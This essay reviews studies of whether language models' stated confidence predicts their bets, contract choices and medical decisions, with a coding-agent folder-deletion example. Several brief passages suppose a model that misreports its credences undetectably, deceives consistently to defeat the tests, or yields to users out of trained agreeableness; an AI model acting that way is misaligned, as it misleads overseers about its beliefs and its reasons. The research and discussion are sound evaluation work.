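In one example, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read statistics about hospital staff. Of the 18% who worked in surgical wards, 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Of the rest, 16% had burnout and 10% had anxiety. Asked how likely a worker called Sam was to have anxiety, the model put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, 11%. The researchers then gave it the same statistics and the beginning of a reply, which broke off after saying that Sam was "most likely to suffer from". The model put 99.08% on "anxiety", although burnout was more likely, at 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%. Continuing the reply, the model calculated both figures correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more common.

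The 99.08% is the probability of the word "anxiety" in a sentence about the most likely condition, not a credence that Sam has anxiety. A model that had done the calculation first would have given nearly all of the probability to "burnout". So the model made a mistake, but perhaps only because it had to name a condition before comparing the alternatives.

Mondal and colleagues found similar gaps in ten open models. When a text described a single roll of a die, Llama gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities. When the text first mentioned an earlier roll, the probabilities for the next one shifted towards or away from the earlier number. An earlier coin flip also skewed the models' continuations, but most models still answered multiple-choice questions about coins correctly.

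These probabilities are hard to treat as beliefs about dice. A model continuing a text predicts what a writer would put next, and writers who invent dice rolls are not very random; they may avoid repeating a number. A model could reproduce that habit and still have a credence of 1/6 in each face.

### Betting on forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave models a task closer to a decision. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. The 366 forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events. One example is whether a leading AI company will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

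The researchers measured each model's confidence both by asking it for a number and by looking up the token probabilities of a true-or-false answer. Separately, they presented the website's forecast as a market price, gave the model an imaginary $100 and told it to bet to maximize a given utility function.

Suppose a model has said 0.7 and the market price is 0.5, so a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents. For a model with a credence of *c*, staking *b* dollars on Yes has an expected profit of

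*b* · (*c* / 0.5 − 1) = *b* · (2*c* − 1)

At a credence of 0.7, the expected profit from betting on Yes is 40 cents for every dollar staked. If utility is linear, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, the consistent bet is all $100 on Yes, with an expected profit of $40. Putting the $100 on No has an expected loss of $40. If the model bets on No anyway and is maximizing expected profit, its credence in Yes must be below 0.5. The bet doesn't narrow the credence down further, because No is the best bet at both 0.49 and 0.01.

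Pal and colleagues also used logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. The model's credence *c* can then be calculated from the size of its bet. At a price of *m*, the best stake on Yes is (*c* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) of the capital, and the best stake on No is (*m* − *c*) / *m*. In the example, a model with a credence of 0.7 should bet $40 on Yes. A $20 bet on No would imply a credence of 0.4, since (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2.

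Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could do this kind of task by having them bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the seven models chose the right side every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake right. The seventh, Gemma, chose the wrong side in two of four cases.

The models' Metaculus bets matched their stated confidence much less well. A model's confidence favours Yes when it is above the market price and No when it is below, so a model that says 0.3 when the price is 0.2 should bet on Yes. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own figures more often than not. The models weren't betting at random, because the sides they chose under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 0.9.

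The models may have deferred to the market. Each model gave its confidence before seeing the price, which reflected the views of at least 100 forecasters, so it could reasonably have moved its estimate towards the price afterwards. But moving from 0.7 towards a price of 0.5 produces something like 0.6, which still favours Yes, so partial deference can explain a small bet but not a bet on No. A model that accepted the price completely would have no reason to prefer either side, and since the prompt required a bet, it might contradict its earlier figure half the time. Deference still doesn't explain why some models did so more than half the time.

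Risk aversion doesn't explain these bets either. Someone who dislikes risk will stake less on Yes but won't buy No tickets they consider overpriced.

The models may have misunderstood the task, even though most of them passed the coin test. Consider again the model that says 0.3 when the price is 0.2. It should bet on Yes, but if it simply bets on what it expects to happen, it will choose No. A fair coin can't reveal this confusion because neither side is more likely than the other. The wording may have contributed too. The sample Metaculus prompt includes a worked example in which the estimate is above the price and the right bet is on Yes, and a model could have copied this. (One of the examples in the coin prompt is wrong. It recommends staking $13.30 on No where the formula gives $40.)

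Alternatively, the confidence figure may never have been the model's credence. This is especially likely for token probabilities, since a model with a credence of 0.6 in an event may still give the answer "true" a probability of 0.98. At a market price of 0.8, the token probability would support betting Yes, but the model's credence would support betting No. If the model bet No, the researchers would record a contradiction even though the bet matched its credence. Across all their experiments, token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.428, compared with 0.127 for stated numbers.

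### Searching and standing firm

Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and measured how confident they were in their answers. In a separate conversation, they repeated each question and offered a search tool. The prompt said the tool would reliably give correct answers and told the models to use it only if they were unsure.

The confidence level that counts as unsure could reasonably differ between models, so the researchers tested only whether each model searched less often when its confidence was higher. They sorted the questions into ten bands by confidence and scored the order of the bands' search rates. The score runs from 1 for a perfect ordering, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a complete reversal. Most scores were positive but well short of 1, and the scores for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0.

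A general reluctance to search wouldn't by itself lower this score, but confidence figures that vary little, like those of the small Qwen models, could. If a model reports 95% confidence in nearly every answer, ten bands can't separate the answers it is surer of from the rest. The models may also have doubted the promise that the tool was reliable, or taken "unsure" to mean having no answer.

In the remaining experiment, a user challenged the model's answers to questions on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, for example by telling the model it was wrong. If a model is guided by its confidence, it should change its answer more often when it is less confident. On the same scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

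Llama's score depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. It was 0.59 when they sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed with the original, but 0.04 when they used token probabilities. On one set of factual questions, the two methods gave 0.64 and −0.89. Both calculations used the same decisions by Llama to keep or change its answers, so the claim that it ignored its own confidence depends on token probabilities being the right measure of that confidence.

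A user's challenge is also evidence, so even a confident model has some reason to change its mind if the user seems to know the subject. A model may also keep its opinion but give in because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Even if stated confidence accurately predicted whether a model stands by its answer, the confidence figure might not be the model's credence that the answer is right. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the figure may mainly reflect how firmly the model is committed to its answer.

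Across all three designs, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration. Seven models are too few for precise estimates, and the individual correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. But one would expect a weak relation if a model can learn to report accurate probabilities without using them to make decisions.

The three open models became more consistent under challenge when the prompt asked them to end their first answer with a percentage. Their average score rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling. Each model reads its stated percentage before it responds to the challenge, so the percentage may influence the response directly.

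### Taking on work when failure costs money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut 2025; ICLR 2026) found a much closer fit between confidence and choice. The researchers offered models contracts to write short Python programs, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and for each contract it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences per model, with tasks chosen so that the model could do half of them.

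If a model wins $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, and cares only about expected profit, it should accept whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. All the models overestimated their chances, which cost them money, but their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. In nearly all its choices, each model accepted when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined when it was below.

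Barkan and colleagues used each model's cut-off to infer how it valued gains and losses, so the cut-off didn't have to be 0.5. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far switches from declining to accepting at a confidence of 0.7. If winning $1 has a utility of 1, losing $1 must have a utility of −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3. By this method, every model was risk-averse.

A model that states 60% confidence and declines the contract can therefore count as consistent, even though it gives up an expected profit of 20 cents. It is fairly easy to score well on this test, because the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted the decisions at each level of winnings and then measured the fit on those same decisions. A model that accepts almost every contract will fit a very low cut-off almost perfectly. The prompt also told models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing,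 which may explain some of the apparent risk aversion.

More importantly, each model gave its estimate and then its decision in a single reply. A model that has just written "40%" may go on to write "NO" because that is how such a reply would normally continue, whatever its credence. Pal and colleagues kept the report and the choice in separate conversations, which prevents this but allows the model to reach a different view each time. So a single reply probably overstates a model's consistency, and separate conversations may understate it.

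The results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 show how the fit can hide a change in belief. By the fifth contract, the model accepted only about half of its offers, although its average stated chance of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion, so that a small loss of confidence put many contracts below the cut-off. But the earlier failures may have made the model less confident than it reported.

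Todasco's pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), had three models predict whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and stake between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. They were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, but on only 74% of bets of up to 1,000. The predictors had a million coins to spread over 150 bets in the first round, so it made sense to save the large stakes for the safest predictions. Todasco compared the stakes with the results, not with stated probabilities, so the study can't show whether a model that said 90% would have bet accordingly. It does suggest that a model's choice of stake can contain information about its confidence that a plain yes or no leaves out.

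Newer models also overestimate their chances. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, predicted a success rate on command-line tasks that was 13 to 15 percentage points too high.

### Newer models and clearer payoffs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make bad decisions because their beliefs are bad or because they fail to act on their beliefs. They gave models tables of past cases from which the probability of an outcome in a new case could be worked out. A model reported this probability in one session and made decisions in other sessions, with a stated penalty for each kind of mistake.

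They divide the loss from a decision into two parts. The first is the loss from acting on the model's reported probability instead of the true one. The second is the loss from doing something other than the best action given the report, and it can be negative. Suppose the folder has a backup, so that deleting it gains 1 if it is unused and loses 4 if it is in use, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.85 that it is unused. Deleting is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If the model reports 0.7, deleting would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 at that probability, so the model should leave the folder alone, which would lose the 0.25. If it deletes the folder anyway, it avoids that loss, and the second part is −0.25.

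Gemini 3.5 Flash had a slightly negative second part on the hardest tables when it reasoned at length, meaning its decisions were a little better than they would have been if it had acted on the beliefs it reported. Sun and colleagues note that this could happen if a model bases its decisions on a different belief from the one it reports.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the choice that followed from its reported probability 87.0% of the time without written reasoning and 98.4% of the time with a moderate amount. The researchers then gave it the reported probability and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, agreement rose to 100%, so the few earlier mismatches probably occurred because the model used a different probability when deciding. Without reasoning, agreement was still only 87.7%, so most of those mismatches look like failures to apply the costs, though the model may also not have accepted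 the probability it was given.

These problems are artificial because all the evidence is in the prompt and there are no forecasters to defer to. The results still weaken the case for using GPT-4o's bets to predict what current models do when they have time to reason.

Models may also treat bets differently from other decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented the same decision as a bet, as a choice with a penalty for each kind of error, and as an instruction to act above a given probability. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet. The effect was mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested this way.

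Language models sometimes make choices that no credence could justify. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven open models could answer questions themselves or consult an expert for a fee deducted from their score. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. The highest fee was at least 1.5 points, so even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 or less, and guessing would always have scored higher. At that fee, the models still consulted the expert between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly did so more than half the time.

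Neither low confidence nor risk aversion can justify asking for help on those terms. An observer who assumed that the models wanted points and inferred their credences from their choices would get nonsensical results. Still, when waiting for the expert carried no penalty, all seven models asked for help more often on questions where their calibrated confidence was lower.

Part of the difficulty seems to be working out which action has the higher expected score. In a separate test, the models picked that action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when they had to calculate the expected scores from probabilities and penalties, but 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when the prompt supplied the scores. Irrelevant wording also affected their choices. Five of the seven models asked for help more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds.

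*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) looks for similar failures when models can abstain and wrong answers carry penalties. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks models' reports against their decisions without assuming any particular utility function.

### What one report and one choice can show

A mismatch has several possible explanations, and they don't all predict the same mistakes.

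| Explanation | What it could produce | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model defers to a price, a user or an expert | Small bets, or an arbitrary side if it defers completely; giving way when challenged | Ask for its probability again after it has seen the price or the challenge |
| It is averse to risk | Small bets and declined contracts, but no bets on the overpriced side | Make the stakes smaller |
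| It misunderstands the task or miscalculates | Bets on the likelier outcome instead of the cheaper one; choices that make no sense at any credence | Supply the probability and ask only for the choice |
| The stated number was never its credence | Choices that fit some other measure of its confidence better | Compare the same choices with several measures |

Even if an observer could rule out the first three, a single pair would be weak evidence about the last. Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that a model's stated figures guide its bets and that they are unrelated to them. If the figures guide its bets, the two match 90% of the time, allowing for slips. If not, they match half the time. One matching bet raises the probability that the figures guide its bets from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, while one contrary bet lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The contrary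 bet is more informative, but it could still be a slip. If nine bets out of ten match, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the figures guide the bets.

The developer with the folder has even less evidence than these researchers. The developer has only one report and one refusal from the agent, and nobody told the agent how much a lost project or the extra disk space would matter.

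## Tests of whether one belief explains both reports and decisions

The developer would learn much more from several hundred reports and decisions than from one of each. For every folder, the developer could ask the agent how likely it is to be unused, ask in a fresh session whether to delete it, and find out later whether anyone needed it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, later revised as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out the conditions such a record must meet if the stated probabilities are the beliefs behind the decisions.

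### Two conditions on the record

Suppose the agent gives each of 100 folders a 90% chance of being unused, and 90 of them are. It deletes half of the folders. If the 90% reflects all the relevant information the agent used, its choice among the folders was random, and each half should contain about 45 unused folders. But if all 50 deleted folders turn out to be unused, the agent almost certainly responded to some difference between the folders, such as a recent edit, that its figure didn't reflect. In that case, 90% wasn't the credence that guided the deletions.

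So the decision must carry no further information about the truth for someone who already has the stated probability. With *a* for the decision, θ for the truth and *p* for the stated probability, statisticians write this as

*a* ⊥ θ | *p*

and say that *p* is sufficient. Sufficiency doesn't require good calibration. If only 60 of the 100 folders were unused, each half should contain about 30.

The other condition is monotonicity, which means that as the agent's stated probability for a claim rises, it should more often choose the action that is better if the claim is true. An agent is not using its stated probabilities as credences if it deletes 30% of the folders it says are 70% likely to be safe to delete, 60% of those it puts at 80%, and only 20% of those it puts at 90%.

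Neither condition is enough on its own. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers. It satisfies sufficiency because its decisions carry no information about the truth, but its reports do not guide its decisions.

### Doing without the agent's utilities

A single refusal may reflect either a low credence or a great fear of mistakes, but comparing many choices avoids this problem. With *g* as the gain from deleting an unused folder and *l* as the loss from deleting one in use, the expected utility of deletion can be written as

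*p* · (*g* + *l*) − *l*

This increases linearly with *p* as long as *g* + *l* is positive. The utilities determine how high *p* must be before the agent deletes the folder, but they can't make deletion more attractive when *p* is 80% than when it is 90%.

Sufficiency doesn't depend on particular utilities either. Deleting has the same expected utility for all folders with the same *p*, so any variation in the agent's choices among them must come from chance, which the framework allows for. The framework also covers agents that overweight small probabilities, as people often do, so this kind of risk aversion can't explain a failure of sufficiency.

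The tests assume that the agent's utilities stay the same across cases. An agent might spare large folders because losing one would be worse, without realizing that large folders are also more likely to be in use. Its deletions would then help predict which folders are in use, beyond what its stated figures predict, even if those figures were its real credences.

Allowing any utilities also makes some kinds of misreporting impossible to detect. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6 that three folders are unused, but subtracts 0.3 from each before reporting it. There is a backup, so it deletes a folder when its credence is above 0.8. An observer sees it delete the folders it reported at 0.6 and 0.55 and keep the one it reported at 0.3. Because the deleted folders have the higher reported probabilities, these choices fit an agent that believes its own reports and minds a wrong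 deletion about as much as it values the disk space. The observer can't distinguish that agent from the actual one, which minds a wrong deletion four times as much as it values the disk space.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that meets both conditions is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some rational agent that holds the reported beliefs. They regard meeting the conditions as closer to failing to refute the reports than to confirming them, and say that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet them.

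### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to medical diagnosis. Two of the four tasks used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used imaginary patients generated from statistical models of fever and of crying in infants, built by an expert in paediatric medicine. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, which they count as two models, and the open models DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used 200 patients per task and repeated the questions five times.

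In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, it said whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers treated these answers as a yes, a no or a deferral. Experiments with people can't separate reports from decisions as cleanly, because people remember what they said.

Sufficiency failed for all 16 pairs of model and task. In every pair, the decision carried information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict whether each patient had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the decision would not improve the predictions.

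| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the failures are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

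The monotonicity test needs an extra step when there are three possible actions, because deferrals may become more common and then rarer as the probability rises. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five bands and gave each action a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much better the action is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The average weight of the model's actions should rise from each band to the next.

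For example, an agent might be able to leave a folder alone, ask the developer or delete it, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Stated probability of "unused" | Leaves | Asks | Deletes | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The smallest rise is 0.35, so the choices are strictly monotone even though the agent asks most often in the middle band. Since nobody knows the real weights, Yamin and colleagues computed the weights most favourable to the model. With those weights, the smallest rise was clearly positive in nine of the 16 pairs. In six others it might have been zero, and in one, Llama on fever, the average fell slightly between two bands.

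Four of the six uncertain results involve diabetes. A model that gave nearly every patient the same answer would produce results like these. It would also easily satisfy sufficiency, because a decision that rarely varies carries little information. A coding agent with a fixed rule against deletion would satisfy sufficiency too, whatever figures it reported, because its decision about deletion would never vary.

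### Noise in the reports

A stated probability can fail the sufficiency test without being insincere. When Yamin and colleagues asked the same question again, the figure typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose the coding agent has a credence of 0.9 that certain folders are unused and 0.7 for an equal number of others, but sometimes reports 80% for both kinds. With a backup, it deletes only the folders with a credence of 0.9. Among the folders it put at 80%, about 90% of the deleted ones will be unused, compared with 70% of the rest. The decision provides extra information because the report was imprecise, even though both are based on the same credence.

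Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients actually had the condition, and sufficiency still failed in all 16 pairs. In 15 of them, the estimate of the extra information went up. The adjustment can give several neighbouring probabilities the same new value, so it may remove distinctions that the model had made.

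The researchers also told the models that each probability would be scored by its squared distance from the truth, which rewards reporting one's real credence. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 by about as much as asking again did. Llama's answers changed by 0.22 on average, more than twice their usual variation.

A model's probabilities can guide its decisions even if they are inconsistent with one another. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody opened the folder this month. It would give "unused" a probability of 95% if nobody had opened it and 65% if somebody had. Its overall probability should then be the average, 80%, so if it says 90% it is incoherent. Yamin and colleagues checked the medical probabilities in this way. The models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't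 necessarily do well on this one.

Someone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes how a bettor could combine a model's forecasts about share prices to make a guaranteed profit. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the profit averaged about 21 cents per $100 staked and was at least $1 per $100 in six of 100 sets of forecasts. These amounts are small, but larger than rounding could produce. A model whose bets perfectly matched its forecasts would still be exposed to such losses, because the forecasts themselves are incoherent.

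### One number behind sixteen answers

If each report is a noisy reading of a belief, combining many answers should reveal more about that belief. Smolin and Wilder did this for nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They took an interpretationist approach, testing whether a single unobserved number per case, the model's latent belief, can predict its answers to many questions.

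The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model considered whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves, and the model judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

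Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked the model to give a likelihood as a number, a point on a five-point scale or one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these let the model set its own standard, and the other 12 specified a probability cut-off, how bad errors would be or the terms of a bet.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a latent belief *z* between 0 and 1. When a model states a probability, the figure varies around *z*. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability that the model acts is given by

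logit Pr(*a_j* = 1 | *z*) = α_*j* + β_*j* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), and *a_j* = 1 means that the model acts. The two constants are the same for every case. Together they determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β_*j*, which must be positive, determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point.

Suppose the coding agent's tipping point is 0.8. If β is 2, it deletes a folder 84% of the time when its latent belief is 0.9 and 25% of the time when it is 0.7. If β is 10, it deletes the folder almost every time at 0.9 and almost never at 0.7. The higher β makes the agent behave much more like someone applying a fixed threshold.

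The restriction to such simple curves is important because a complicated enough formula could encode any set of answers in one number, and a good fit would then not be evidence about belief. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a higher latent belief must make every action more likely.

They estimated the constants from one group of cases and made predictions for another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the answers. They measured success mainly by concordance. Concordance is how often, when the model chose to screen only one of two patients, the prediction gives the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

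The most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the latent belief explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. The predictions barely changed when each case had two latent numbers instead of one, or when the curves were more flexible. For the strongest models, the method also worked well on domains and ways of posing a decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants.

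One stated probability was nearly as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. For the best models, it provided over 90% of the improvement over guessing that the other answers provided. For example, if predictions from all the other answers had a concordance of 0.90 and predictions from the stated probability alone had one of 0.87, the stated probability would provide 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement over guessing (0.50), or about 93%. A developer could therefore ask one question instead of 16 with little loss, at least on tasks like these.

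Smolin and Wilder also checked sufficiency using the latent belief instead of a single stated figure. For highly capable models, the average remaining link between decisions and the truth was below 5% on their scale. This supports the idea that noisy reports caused some of the earlier failures, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they inferred the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so that decision had less information left to add.

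### The same decision as a cut-off, a cost or a bet

Twelve of the decision questions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model had to decide whether to

- screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%;
- screen a patient when missing a case costs nine times as much as a needless screening;
- accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

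An agent that maximizes expected utility should use the same cut-off in all three versions, since *l* / (*g* + *l*) is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. Smolin and Wilder also used cut-offs of 5%, 20% and 33.3%. They then estimated the latent belief at which each model switched from declining to acting.

GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed cut-offs, no matter how the question presented them. The weaker models' cut-offs varied with the presentation. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might make these models' greater caution about bets reasonable.

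They don't conclude that the weaker models lacked beliefs. They think such a model may have a degree of belief that influences all its answers without being a probability it can use in a formula. Similarly, a person may be more confident of catching the 8:15 train than the 8:05, and plan their mornings accordingly, without having a probability for either that they could use to decide which bets to take.

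### Why the betting studies found larger mismatches

These results look very different from those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against their own stated confidence. The studies tested different models, gave them different tasks and measured success differently.

The age and ability of the models probably explain part of the gap. Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o and other systems that are now old, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were much less predictable than the strongest ones on the same questions. But the two studies have no models in common, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to better models.

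The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder put all the case-specific evidence in the prompt, and a model could decline a bet. Pal and colleagues' models had to choose a side after seeing a market price that gave them reason to revise their estimates.

The choice of measure may matter just as much, because concordance depends only on order, whereas Pal and colleagues checked whether each bet was on the right side of a price. Suppose the price is 0.5, and a model states probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90 for four events. It must bet on each, and it bets No on the first three and Yes on the last. Concordance is 1, because the event it bet Yes on has the highest stated probability. But all four probabilities are above the price, so the model should have bet Yes every time, and three of its bets are wrong. Smolin and Wilder's estimates of where models switch would reveal this error, but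 their concordance scores wouldn't.

Noise makes wrong-side bets more likely too. A model that says 55% when asked may have a different estimate when it bets. If its estimates vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 31% of them will be below a price of 50%. But noise alone can't explain why the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

Smolin and Wilder's results are the better guide to how a capable current model will decide when it has the evidence in front of it and the question is clear. GPT-5.5's decisions also agreed closely with its reported probabilities, which supports this view. There is less reason to expect such agreement when an agent has to deal with other people's opinions or work out the payoffs for itself. It would help a developer to check the point at which the agent switches from refusing to acting, as well as whether its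 choices come in the right order.

### What a sceptic can deny

Wilder, who worked on both papers, argues in an essay that being predictable isn't enough for a model to have beliefs. An observer can explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so a model has beliefs only if its behaviour can be predicted from what a roughly rational agent would believe and do. Wilder thinks strong models come close enough to this standard that it is useful to talk about their beliefs, at least in simple tasks.

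A sceptic can raise the thermostat objection again, since a much simpler system would also pass. A hospital calculator could add up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, then compare the total with whatever cut-off the doctor enters. One number would predict all its outputs perfectly. Dennett's reply works here too, because the calculator's formula already explains everything it does, whereas no comparably short formula explains how GPT-5.6 Terra judges kidney patients, werewolves and survey experiments. But the reply relies on a view of belief that the sceptic may not share.

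The model also needn't store the latent belief anywhere. The prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, so the model may have worked out a new estimate each time, and Smolin and Wilder found that its estimates depended partly on the reasoning it wrote. Giving the same program the same evidence 16 times could be enough to produce similar estimates. That may count as belief on a dispositional view, but someone who thinks of belief as an inner state would want to look inside the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

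Some of this disagreement is about the word "belief". Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* is a satirical dialogue in which a speaker tries to present a study of language models' decisions. The audience objects to "beliefs", so the speaker offers "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", without satisfying anyone. The speaker points out that people's reported beliefs also change with the method of asking and don't always explain their decisions. One reader commented that "belief" still makes it easy to think of a program as a person. That concern is a reason to define the word carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a model's stated probability of 90% predicts what the model will do.

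Consistent deception could mislead Smolin and Wilder's method. A model hiding a patient's illness could give low probabilities and recommend against screening in all 16 answers, and the method would then find a single, highly predictive latent belief that the patient was healthy. The neutral questions in MASK have the same weakness, and adding decisions helps only if the model's deception is less consistent in its decisions than in its statements.

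The decisions in both studies are also very close to reports. Yamin and colleagues' prompt defines a "yes" decision as meaning that the patient is likely to have the condition, so the model is nearly answering the probability question again. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study vary more, but the model still picks one of two listed options, and no patient gets a test as a result. Smolin and Wilder list multi-step decisions as future work. A coding agent that inspects a folder, runs commands and sees their results has many more opportunities to depart from the probability it gave at the start.

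## Whether the answer and the action come from the same believer

If the developer asks for a probability in one session and a decision in another, the agent that decides has no record of the earlier figure. Many studies that compare models' reports with their decisions use separate sessions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, elicited each probability in a separate conversation that didn't mention actions or payoffs, and averaged five answers.

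Researchers separate the answer from the action because asking for a belief can change a later choice. Rutstrom and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, had people repeatedly play a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Scoring players on the accuracy of their stated beliefs changed how some of them played, though only in the early rounds and only among players with very uneven payoffs. Unscored questions had no such effect. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations to avoid any such effect in models.

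But a report and a decision can only be inconsistent if they came from the same subject. If one colleague says a folder is 90% likely to be unused and another refuses to delete it, neither has contradicted themselves. A single person can contradict themselves, as participants did in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*. They played 14 games and also predicted their opponents' moves, and in almost half of the games they didn't choose the best response to their own prediction. Each participant was clearly one person, but it is much less clear whether two sessions with a coding agent involve one believer.

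### Weights, conversations and personas

The simplest answer is that the believer is the model, as defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are the same in every conversation, so both of the developer's sessions would involve the same believer.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that users talk to something tied to the memory of a single conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model itself as what users talk to. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because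 a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once.

If each conversation has its own believer, the developer's two sessions involve two believers with the same training. Whatever the agent learns in one session is unavailable in the other unless somebody passes it on.

Jonathan Birch thinks that even a single conversation doesn't contain a lasting subject, because too little connects one step to the next beyond the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores intermediate results from earlier words and uses them to produce later ones. When Anthropic's Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If the conversation moves to another machine, the same model can rebuild these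 intermediate results almost exactly by reprocessing the transcript. A different model would produce its own and might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models mid-conversation probably brings in a new mind, while Chalmers would say that the same subject continues.

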